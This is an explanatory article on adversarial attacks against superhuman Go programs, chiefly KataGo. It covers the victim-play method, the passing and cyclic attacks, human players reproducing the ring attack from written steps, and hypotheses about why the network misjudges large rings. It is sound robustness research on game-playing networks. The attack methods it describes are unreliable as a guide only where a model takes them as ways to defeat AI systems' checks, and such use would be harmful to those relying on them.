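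Wu describes how he trained KataGo on this one problem in a post on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. He started from the strongest network of the 19-day run and trained it for another week on the same 28 graphics processors. About 70% of self-play games began from the problem. A sixth of these used the original position, and the rest used positions from human solutions and from the lines KataGo itself preferred early in the week. The other 30% were ordinary games, to preserve its general strength.

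KataGo learned only from its own games, without the human verdict on any of these positions. But winning was too coarse a goal for finding the exact score, so Wu adjusted White's point bonus in each game to the value KataGo currently estimated to be fair. A mistake of one or two points could then lose the game.

The training worked well. KataGo confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, and it responded to single-liberty differences in the main fights. It rediscovered one of the strangest human moves only in the last few days, so a much shorter run would probably have missed it. It also proposed three new moves. The best human line had Black winning by three points, but KataGo favoured White by two points, or at least one. The margin was uncertain partly because KataGo couldn't yet play under Japanese scoring rules.

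This wasn't a proof, and Wu said that some of KataGo's estimates were still overconfident or underconfident when he played the lines out. In places KataGo needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. No comparison run started only from the original position, so it's unclear how much KataGo depended on the human solutions. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2019)* nevertheless presents a new KataGo-assisted solution beside the human analysts' own from 2015.

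### Repairs after the fact

Each repair to KataGo came after people had noticed a weakness. Wu gave the network the ladder answers as an input, and he added games starting from the flying dagger and problem 120 because programs were known to fail there. Leela Zero's 40-block network is a partial exception, since it learned simple ladders through self-play alone.

In his 2019 post on problem 120, Wu also listed large-scale fights and unusual shapes as known problems for otherwise superhuman programs, and suggested that self-play explores some strategies too little. He asked whether there was a more general remedy than training on one problem at a time.

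How well current networks read ladders is poorly documented, and there seems to be no published test of KataGo's latest networks on a standard set of them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still uses ELF OpenGo's 2019 results as its example. It also notes that programs of this kind haven't definitively solved a notoriously difficult *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem. Deep blind spots do persist outside ladders, even on small boards. According to KataGo Opening Books' *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries*, KataGo can still misjudge some branches of one sharp 8×8 opening after millions of visits.

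## How were the attacks that beat KataGo found, and how well did they work?

Players noticed ladder blindness and the trouble with the flying dagger while using Go programs for other purposes. In 2022, Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for KataGo's weaknesses by training a program solely to beat it. This adversary found two ways to win. The first exploits a quirk of how computers score the game, and a hand-written rule stopped it. The second gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then captures it. This second attack is the clearest known case of a confident misjudgment, because it works in game after game while KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%.

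### Earlier attacks on self-play programs

The method comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned games such as a penalty shootout through self-play. An opponent trained only against one fixed robot could beat that robot. But the robots were well below human level, so perhaps they were just poor players. KataGo was a harder test, and there is also a theoretical reason to expect the attack to fail on it. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and a program as strong as KataGo might be close to that strategy.

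Michael Dennis, one of the team, built a board by hand that hinted at a weakness in KataGo. Black can win from this position by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects those two; otherwise, Black connects any two. Once all the groups are connected, Black captures a huge white group. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. No normal game would reach this position, so the team still had to find out whether an opponent could start from an empty board and lead KataGo into a position it would misplay.

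Two other groups attacked Go programs. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent to exploit a fixed copy of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues say their method rests on the same key idea, but they attacked KataGo, whose strength is better known. The AlphaZero copy was proprietary and had never played people or KataGo, and estimates of its level range from about 300th in the world to slightly superhuman, depending on which program is used as the reference. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, edited positions instead of playing whole games. By adding two meaningless stones, they could make KataGo choose a losing move for at least one position in 58% of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. When they checked their examples with amateur players, the move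 was obviously bad in 90% of them. KataGo used only 50 visits, and a real opponent can't add two extra stones to the board, but the result suggests that KataGo can make serious errors in positions close to ordinary ones.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues modified KataGo's own training program so that an adversary learns by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. They call this method victim-play.

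The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. This is called grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has it. During a game, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any player.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest victim's, and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position. Its weights were initially random because copying KataGo's network would have broken the access rule. The team also thought a random start would make the adversary more likely to find weaknesses instead of just learning to play good Go.

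An adversary that starts as a random network loses almost every game to KataGo and learns little about how to win from a long run of losses. The team therefore kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as who ends up owning each point, so the adversary could learn from lost games. They also started it against weak victims, using the versions of KataGo's network that Wu has published from throughout its training. The adversary first played an early version and moved on to a later one once it was winning more than half its games.

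The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, its policy network would have learned to imitate KataGo.

The remaining change was to the tree search. An ordinary search uses the program's own networks for both sides and looks for the opponent's strongest replies. The adversary's search treats the two sides differently. On its own turn in position $x$, it tries the move that leads to the position $c$ with the highest value of

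$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average score of the positions searched after that move, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's policy network gives the move, $S$ counts visits, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. This is the usual rule. On KataGo's turn, the search draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's policy network outputs for that position. The averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move, the kind that the adversary's network never trained on.

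As a result, a trap with an obvious reply scores well in the adversary's search as long as KataGo's policy network gives that reply a low probability. An ordinary search would score the same trap badly because it would soon find the reply.

The simulated KataGo doesn't search, so the method underestimates the strength of a victim that does. Wang and colleagues built another version that runs a full search for KataGo at each of its simulated turns. This version models the victim much better, but it multiplies the compute needed by the victim's number of visits, and they trained with the version that needs less compute.

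*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* judged an attack by its win rate and by how much computation it took to train. If an adversary needed more computation than KataGo did, its wins might only mean that it had become a better Go player.

### The passing attack

Training the first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. That is at most 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's strongest reliably rated network, which took at least 15,881 GPU-days. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against that network when the network played without search.

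The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. The adversary then places a few easily captured stones in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Human players would agree to remove the stray stones as dead, and KataGo would win by a huge margin. Under the computer rules, stones stay on the board unless an algorithm can prove them dead, and an empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. A few stray stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

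Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, because it affects play only under computer rules. But KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and computer rules were at least as common in its training as any others. Another suspected cause of KataGo's early passing was a setting that makes it friendlier to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched that setting off.

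KataGo's own estimates suggest that it misjudged these positions. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that it would win 98.6% of the same games, and it won 98.8%, so a network of this type can learn to evaluate such positions. The team guesses that KataGo's network couldn't because these games look so different from the ones it trained on in self-play.

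The Go players were still right that the attack is shallow. Two passes end the game, and a computer can then count the board, so a short search can find the loss without relying on the value network. The first version of the paper reported that the adversary won 54% of games when KataGo used 64 visits. When the team later repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches, 8 visits cut the adversary's win rate to 15.3%. Without search, KataGo could lose this way to almost any opponent, and one of its older networks lost every game to a script that played random legal moves.

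To block the attack, the team prevented KataGo from passing unless it had no legal moves outside territory that was already permanently safe. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

But the rule created a new weakness, because passing is sometimes the best move. In a standoff called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. In one such position, KataGo would normally pass and win by 8.5 points, but the patched version had to play into the standoff and lost by 25.5. Another adversary, whose training started from an early KataGo network instead of random numbers, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

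### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. It trained against ten older networks and then against the strongest one, which played first without search and then with more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move. In these later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

The result is the cyclic adversary, named after the cyclic group, whose stones form a large closed ring around other stones. The adversary used 600 visits per move in the main tests. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which should make it clearly superhuman, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched version and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original. The second figure matters more because it rules out the possibility that the adversary was exploiting the patch.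 The adversary still won most games when KataGo searched at least a million positions per move.

This attack took much more compute than the first, at 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of what was used to train KataGo. It trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but games against an opponent that searches for a long time are slow to generate. A version saved after 7.6% of KataGo's training compute already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

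Older versions of the paper give lower win rates. The first, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, appeared before the cyclic attack existed and claimed over 50% against a nearly superhuman KataGo. Wang and colleagues reported over 80% in a 2022 workshop version, and in January 2023 they reported over 77% against KataGo using enough search to be superhuman. They then trained the cyclic adversary further, against victims that searched more, and reported over 97% in the version published at a machine learning conference that July. These win rates are for different adversaries and different amounts of search, so the rise from 50% to 97% doesn't measure how much a single attack improved.

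The adversary won in other ways before it settled on rings. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reviewed sample games from throughout its training. Each early win came from a key capture that KataGo had misjudged, usually only a few moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, but Pelrine found no consistent strategy behind these wins. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary's method was to let KataGo build one enormous group with few liberties and to surround it with ko fights and stones in atari. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and lose the whole group. This method beat the strongest network without search but almost never worked against 4,096 visits. Rings became the usual method at about 270 million steps. The adversary reliably beat KataGo with search only near 500 million steps, when it began to reach positions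 in which the ring was doomed several moves before the capture.

The weakest network in the sample became harder to beat as the attack improved. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the big group, though it didn't seem to recognize the traps any better. A stronger network was easier to trap because it wastes fewer moves.

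### A typical game

Pelrine analysed one win in detail. The adversary played White, and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White's opening moves were poor, and KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning passed 90% before move 10. A strong human in Black's position would have been ahead too.

At move 20, the adversary, playing White, began a small square-shaped group that any normal player would call dead, in one quarter of the board. It builds such a group in game after game. Elsewhere it played near the edges, which left the centre to Black. Black's stones surrounded the small group and linked up on its far side, forming a ring.

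At move 74, White started using its "dead" stones in a second encirclement, this time around the ring. The encirclement took more than a hundred moves. Black was strong in the area and often played elsewhere instead of answering, which would have been efficient if the ring had been safe.

Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring and won by a wide margin. The saving moves were simple, and Pelrine thought someone who had played for only a few months might find them. After move 189 the ring could not escape and Black's position was lost, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

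Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it failed to capture the ring when it could have done so at once or on its next turn, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would leave the ring undefended. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement before any capture was possible, usually with the tidying-up moves players make when comfortably ahead. So KataGo may have won some of these games without judging the ring correctly.

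Results on smaller boards also link the wins to the ring. The adversary trained on every size from 7×7 up, but it won only on boards of 12×12 and larger, the same sizes on which it built rings.

### A winner that loses to beginners

The cyclic adversary is a weak Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, won both of his games against it, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

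The adversary was at a slight disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of the person it was playing. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling its human opponents better would have helped much, because the adversaries do poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, the passing adversary won nearly every game against the network it had trained against, but only about 22% of games against an older, weaker one.

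The ranking is therefore circular. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, the professionals would easily beat any novice, and a novice beats the adversary. A single scale of strength can't represent this. On the Elo scale, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points ahead, making a 17-kyu player by far the strongest in the world. The circular ranking is the best evidence that the adversary exploits a specific fault in KataGo, because if it had won by playing better Go, it would also beat novices.

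### Playing the attack by hand

Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then tried the attack himself, with no computer help during play. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on the server. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere.

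He then gave the same program a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with a nine-stone head start would win practically every game against any person or machine. He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. KataGo used a newer network in that game, which Wu had trained for a tournament and which was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had learned to beat.

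In the game against KataGo, Pelrine played White and had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the position so that Black's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. KataGo was therefore right to complete the ring, but it then failed to defend it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gives steps for carrying out the attack. The player makes a small group with barely enough room to live in the program's territory, lets the program surround it with a ring of stones, and loosely surrounds that ring. The player then fills the ring's liberties, even if the race looks hopeless on a normal count, because the program will often play elsewhere. The player also needs to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The post's author thought that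 this takes good basic skills, but in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, another member mentions a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, who had reported a successful attempt two months earlier.

People disagreed about how much credit the human deserved. Engadget's headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, acknowledged the computer's part. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that people were only carrying out a strategy found by a large training run. The post's author replied that chess players prepare openings with computers and still get credit for their wins. For judging KataGo, it matters more that a person could learn the attack at all. An attack that depended on an exact pattern of stones would be almost impossible to reproduce by hand in a live game. Pelrine played different opponents and his games took different courses,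 so the error must cover a broad class of positions that a person can recognise and describe.

### Other programs

The team also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two programs it had not played before. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched heavily, with limits of 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo, according to FAR AI's *Transfer*. At 80,000 visits, an earlier ELF network had consistently beaten several of the top 30 human players.

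These rates are low, and imprecise because there were so few wins. But a beginner's chance of winning even one game against such a program is practically zero. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Tony Wang pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world. The wins also came from capturing rings, so they weren't lucky results in ordinary play. In the two Leela Zero wins that FAR AI lists, the margins were so large that the adversary must have owned the entire board at the end. Leela Zero kept playing that long because the team had turned off resignation.

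The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's moves, even though it was playing a different program. Pelrine, who could adapt, did much better, winning six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beating it at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai (another open-source program) and Fine Art.

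Wu's tests suggest that these programs judge rings no better than KataGo does, despite the adversary's low win rates against them. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu said he had given ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, and that all of them made the same misjudgment. He attributed the differences in win rate mainly to the adversary having trained only against KataGo, and partly to each program's style, which affects how easily a ring arises.

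Wu, KataGo's author, dated those tests to 2020 or 2021, when the weakness first came to light. He therefore knew at least a year before the attack that the program misjudged rings, but large rings almost never matter in normal games. Wang and colleagues hadn't heard of the weakness when they trained the adversary, and nobody had shown that an opponent could create these positions at will.

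## Why does the network think a doomed ring of stones is safe?

Wang and colleagues measured the log loss of KataGo's predictions throughout its games against the cyclic adversary, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. In games that KataGo lost, the log loss stayed above its usual self-play level for most of the game and fell only 40 to 50 moves before the end. This fits the late collapse of KataGo's estimate in individual games, often one move before the ring was captured, because play can continue for dozens of moves after the capture. In some games the estimate swung back and forth first. In one game that the team picked at random, it changed abruptly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, and then settled on a loss.

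The adversary's estimates moved slowly and were less extreme than KataGo's, but the two networks learned to predict different things. The adversary learned only from games against KataGo, so its estimate includes the chance that KataGo will defend the ring in time, which is uncertain early on. Its training games also contained many captured rings, while KataGo's self-play games contained very few.

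### Counting by passing messages

A person finds a group's liberties by counting each empty point next to it once. KataGo's rules code has to do the same to determine when to remove a group. In comments on the LessWrong post that gives steps for the attack, Wu suggested that KataGo's network learned to count differently.

Wu's explanation starts with the fact that each layer of a convolutional network moves information only between neighbouring points, which also makes ladders hard. He compared passing information this way to a game of telephone. The network also has to learn each step separately, because its layers don't share weights.

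The easiest way for such a network to count liberties is to pass running totals along the stones of a group. For example, a stone that receives 3 from the east and has one empty point above it passes 4 to the west, while another total travels the other way. If the group branches like a tree, every total starts at the end of a branch, and each stone can work out the right number for the whole group. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep circulating and add the same liberties again on every lap. KataGo's 40-block network has two convolutional layers in each block, so in principle a total could travel more than twice around a ring of 30 stones.

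In another comment, Wu described two definitions of a liberty count that the network might have learned. Write $E(s)$ for the set of empty points next to a stone $s$. The exact count for a group $G$ is the number of different empty points next to any of its stones:

$$\ell_{\text{exact}}(G) = \left|\,\bigcup_{s \in G} E(s)\,\right|$$

The running count starts from one stone, counts the empty points next to it, and adds the same count for each neighbouring stone of its colour, without stepping straight back:

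$$\ell_{\text{run}}(s, r) = |E(s)| + \sum_{t \in N(s)\setminus\{r\}} \ell_{\text{run}}(t, s)$$

Here $N(s)$ is the set of stones of the same colour next to $s$, and $r$ is the stone the count has just come from. Wu's version also subtracts a penalty for an empty point that the group borders from several sides, because the sum would otherwise count that point more than once. On a ring the count would never finish, and in a network it stops only when the layers run out.

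The exact count is more elegant mathematically, but the running count is easier to compute because it doesn't need a record of which points it has already included. Wu pointed out that programmers make the same mistake. Code that explores a set of connected points without keeping track of the ones it has visited can work on trees but fail on cycles.

### A race that looks won

Suppose a black ring surrounds a small white group, and other white stones surround the ring. Neither the ring nor the inner group has two eyes, and they share no liberties, so this is a simple race. The ring has 4 liberties and the inner group has 6, so Black loses even when moving first. A network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets 8, which would be enough for Black to win even if White moved first.

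The table follows this race from two turns earlier, with Black to move in every row. Black plays elsewhere as long as the double count shows moves to spare, and White fills one of the ring's liberties each turn.

| Ring's real liberties | Double count | Inner group's liberties | True result | Result by the double count | Black's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 6 | Black wins only by attacking now | Black wins with 6 moves to spare | Plays elsewhere |
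| 5 | 10 | 6 | Black loses | Black wins with 4 moves to spare | Plays elsewhere |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | Black loses | Black wins with 2 moves to spare | Plays elsewhere |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Black loses | Black wins only by attacking now | Attacks |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Black loses | Black loses | Too late |

Black makes the losing mistake in the first row, where the double count shows a comfortable win. The double count doesn't show a loss until the ring has two liberties left. It overstates the total by the number of liberties that remain, so the error shrinks as the capture approaches. If KataGo's network counts this way, its estimate should fall sharply only near the capture, and it does.

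Real positions are more complicated because the ring and the inner group often share liberties, either may have an eye, and Black may be able to capture some of the surrounding white stones. Wu's hypothesis doesn't require the count to be exactly double.

The last rows of the table also raise a problem for the hypothesis. According to Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo, the network's inputs mark stones that have one, two or three liberties, so from the fourth row on, the network receives the correct count. If a wrong count were the only fault, the estimate should fall by the time the ring is down to three liberties. But it often falls only one move before the capture, so something else probably also makes the network rate the ring as safe.

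### Why training left the error in place

Exact counting would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and training rewards it only in positions where the two counts differ. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause this problem because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are extremely common in the training games.

Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He wrote that a notable case comes up in professional tournaments only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A network that uses the running count would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of games.

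The 0.1% figure is Wu's impression, not a count of KataGo's self-play games, but he had some further evidence that large rings are rare. Within two months of KataGo's training run starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, the network's predictions for many rings changed dramatically. Wu inferred that such positions must previously have been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent.

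If even one training game in a thousand had included a correctly labeled large ring, KataGo would have had plenty of examples to learn from. So either large rings are far rarer than that, or their labels are often wrong. Wrong labels are likely because, as with other big groups that neither copy of the program can kill, the doomed ring survives to the final count and its owner often wins.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account is qualitatively right. He was more confident in the general explanation, that large rings are hard for convolutional networks and rare in their training data, than in the details of how the network counts.

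### Breaking the ring

The LessWrong post's author doubted that miscounting fully explains the error, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because if KataGo handles inside liberties without a large ring but consistently fails with one, the ring must be the relevant difference.

He had also tested this by editing many positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded and left the other important features alone, the error disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

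Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test with pairs of almost identical boards. In the first pair, which they built by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones breaks the ring but does not change the score, any group's liberties, the best moves, or which groups live or die. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a position from a real game, where changing one stone's colour moved the score by at most a point.

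In the hand-built pair, the best moves and the fate of every group are the same on both boards, but the network's evaluations differ. The number of moves until the capture therefore can't explain why closing the ring changes the network's own evaluation, though it may help explain why the search doesn't correct the network. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about later attacks on KataGo, gwern suggested that the attacks look more like a horizon problem, because they delay the disaster until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. Wu replied that two of the later attacks still work by capturing rings, although they look different.

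### What the network does with a ring

The team also looked for the source of the error by comparing the network's activations on the paired boards, without any search. At layer 26, roughly two thirds of the way through the network, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the team kept the ring position fixed and compared the network with a later version that had trained on rings.

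Two further comparisons suggest that these channels respond to rings. In one pair of boards, the ring was alive and its owner was winning whether or not the ring was closed. The channels still differed between the two boards, though less strongly. The channels did nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards and the stone that differed had no effect on it.

The activation study doesn't show where the error begins. The network that had trained on rings already differed clearly from the older one around layer 21, so the channels at layer 26 may only reflect a mistake made earlier. The team didn't overwrite these channels to see whether the estimate changed, as Du did for ladders, so we don't know whether they cause the misjudgment. The results also don't show whether the channels hold anything like a liberty count.

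No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken this further for rings, although suitable methods exist. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used activation patching and related techniques to study how a chess network represents future positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measured how much small changes to a Go position shifted KataGo's predictions of who would own each point. It studied KataGo's games against itself and AlphaGo's games against professionals, not ring attacks.

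### Not only closed rings

The problem with counting liberties extends beyond rings. In a comment on Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu pointed to positions in which Leela Zero couldn't tell that a large group was in atari. He thought that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that almost always work, rather than a correct general method for counting liberties. The cyclic adversary's earlier method is further evidence, because the huge groups it captured usually weren't rings. Only rings worked against KataGo's search, so they seem to be an especially severe case of a more general weakness.

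The ring doesn't have to be complete, either. Wang and colleagues thought KataGo's network probably also treats a ring with one stone missing as a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a later adversary that gets KataGo to build rings containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. Strong players treat the stones as connected because the owner can still connect them if the opponent plays in the gap. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut a joint. KataGo connects, and the adversary then captures the whole ring.

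Both cases fit Wu's explanation if the network passes its totals across gaps that it treats as connected. That would make sense in ordinary play, because two groups that can't be separated live or die together and effectively pool their liberties. If so, the network isn't counting the liberties of a group as the rules define it, and the formula for the running count is only an approximation.

### A network without convolution

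If the fault lies in passing information from neighbour to neighbour, a network that doesn't rely on this might avoid it. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, while keeping KataGo's inputs and outputs. Their transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points, and in each of its 16 layers every patch can exchange information directly with every other patch. The program learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the error by imitating a convolutional network.

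Training took 563 GPU-days, about 3.5% of what KataGo's strongest network had used when Wang and colleagues attacked it. The new program was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation, so the team checked that it was strong enough for a meaningful test. They estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the human record of 3,877. With 65,536 visits, it rose to ninth place on KGS. According to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*, it also won two of three games against professionals, losing the one that opened with the flying dagger.

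The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits. The team then trained the adversary against the transformer program for another 409 GPU-days. This version won 78% of its games when the program used 65,536 visits, a setting at which the program's estimated rating was superhuman. Pelrine also beat the program by hand.

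In one loss that FAR AI describes, the transformer program badly misjudged its ring. The adversary had formed the inner group by move 49, and the program completed a ring around it on move 248. On move 255 the program captured the inner group, which should have made the ring easier to save. But the adversary played back into the empty space and formed another group there. By move 283 the ring could no longer escape, and the adversary captured it on move 335.

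Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without being convolutional, but convolution might still make it worse. They also trained a ten-block convolutional network with similar settings, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which they took as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust. The convolutional network was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that adversary wasn't exploiting something peculiar to transformers.

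A transformer may also need more than 16 layers to analyse a whole board. It can compare any two patches directly, but working out whether a chain of stones connects them may take several steps. If the network was too shallow, it should have done better than convolutional networks on small boards, where rings are shorter, but it didn't do noticeably better. The adversary still beat it often on 13×13 boards, and KataGo had been vulnerable on 12×12. The transformer program also misjudged an 11×11 ring position that the team built by hand, even with 512 visits. These results make a lack of depth less likely as the cause, but the team didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

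The experiment therefore counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. It provides less evidence about whether the network uses a shortcut for counting. A transformer might have learned a different shortcut that also fails on rings, or might not count liberties at all. Nobody seems to have examined its internal numbers to find out.

### Self-play and the easier rule

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself always faces an opponent with the same strength and reasoning. This may discourage exploration, leaving the program with a method for judging groups that succeeds against its copy but fails on rings. To attack a ring, a player has to make many moves around a small group that looks dead. Neither copy is likely to do this while its own value network rates those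 stones as lost.

More self-play didn't fix the problem in the experiment. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and stayed that way, and both it and the convolutional network generally became more vulnerable as they got stronger. Playing style may explain part of this, since KataGo's weakest network had often escaped the traps by making unnecessary defensive moves.

However, networks trained without self-play can also have trouble with rings. Ju and colleagues trained networks to imitate existing games. According to Tseng and colleagues' summary of the results, the network that mixed convolution with Transformer blocks judged a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. Large rings are very rare in human games too, so both kinds of training may provide too few examples.

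A shortage of examples explains why training doesn't correct the error, but not why the network is so confident. With no information about rings, it might have output something near 50%. An estimate of 99% suggests that it applies a rule learned from other groups, which also gives a clear answer for rings. Wu's running count is one proposal for that rule, but the broader explanation could hold even if he is wrong about it. If two rules fit nearly all the training games, training tends to find the one that is easier to compute.

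People also have little experience with large rings, but even an amateur can tell when one is in danger. They count its liberties using the definition in the rules, which works for shapes they have never seen. KataGo's network has to infer a method from games, and almost none of those games show that an easier method fails on large rings.

The most likely explanation is that the network sees few examples of such rings and tends to learn the easier rule. Self-play keeps the examples scarce and often mislabels those that occur. In the thread where Wu proposed his hypothesis, Tony Wang asked whether convolution or self-play training was to blame. One commenter answered that it could be both, because a network that has difficulty learning the right response will learn various inferior ones instead.

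Two experiments could separate these causes further. Training a strong program from scratch against varied opponents would test how much the lack of variety in self-play matters. Giving the network exact liberty counts for groups with more than three liberties would test whether miscounting is the main fault. Nobody seems to have published either experiment with a test on rings.

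## Can the program catch its own error by searching longer or checking itself?

KataGo looks ahead as well as using its network's initial evaluation of a ring. When it makes its last mistake, the capture is on average only six to eight moves away, so a longer search ought to find it. How much longer the search must be depends on how it chooses which moves to examine.

### The price of an unlikely move

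At every position that a visit passes through, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

This rule is called PUCT. $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions searched so far after $c$, from the point of view of the player to move. On AlphaGo's scale, it runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The prior $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy network gives $c$. $N(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$, and $N$ is the total for all the moves in that position. The constant $k$ sets how much the search explores, and Wu used 1.1 for KataGo.

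The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. The bonus for $c$ grows as the search visits other moves and shrinks each time it visits $c$.

Take a move with a prior of 0.0001, about as improbable as Lee Sedol's move 78, and set $k$ to 1. Suppose the move starts out looking 0.1 worse than the best move, which is five percentage points of winning probability. It has no visits, so its bonus is $0.0001\sqrt{N}$. The best move has nearly all the visits, which makes its own bonus negligible. The unlikely move gets its first visit when

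$$0.0001\sqrt{N} = 0.1, \quad\text{so}\quad N = 1{,}000{,}000$$

If that visit doesn't improve the move's score, the second comes after about 4 million visits and the tenth after 100 million. With a prior of 1%, the first would have come after only a hundred visits. The starting value matters just as much. If the same 1-in-10,000 move had started with the same value as the best move, the search would have tried it after roughly ten thousand visits.

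A program has to assign that starting value before looking at the move. KataGo takes the current position's average value and subtracts up to 0.2, depending on how much of the total prior belongs to moves it has already tried. With the full deduction and Wu's constant, the wait in the example is about 3.3 million visits. KataGo's release notes, under the heading *Graph Search and Other Improvements*, describe a later change that makes the search turn to new moves sooner if the ones it has tried are doing worse than expected. This is sensible in general, but it doesn't help with a ring that the network rates as safe, because the moves already tried seem to be doing as well as expected.

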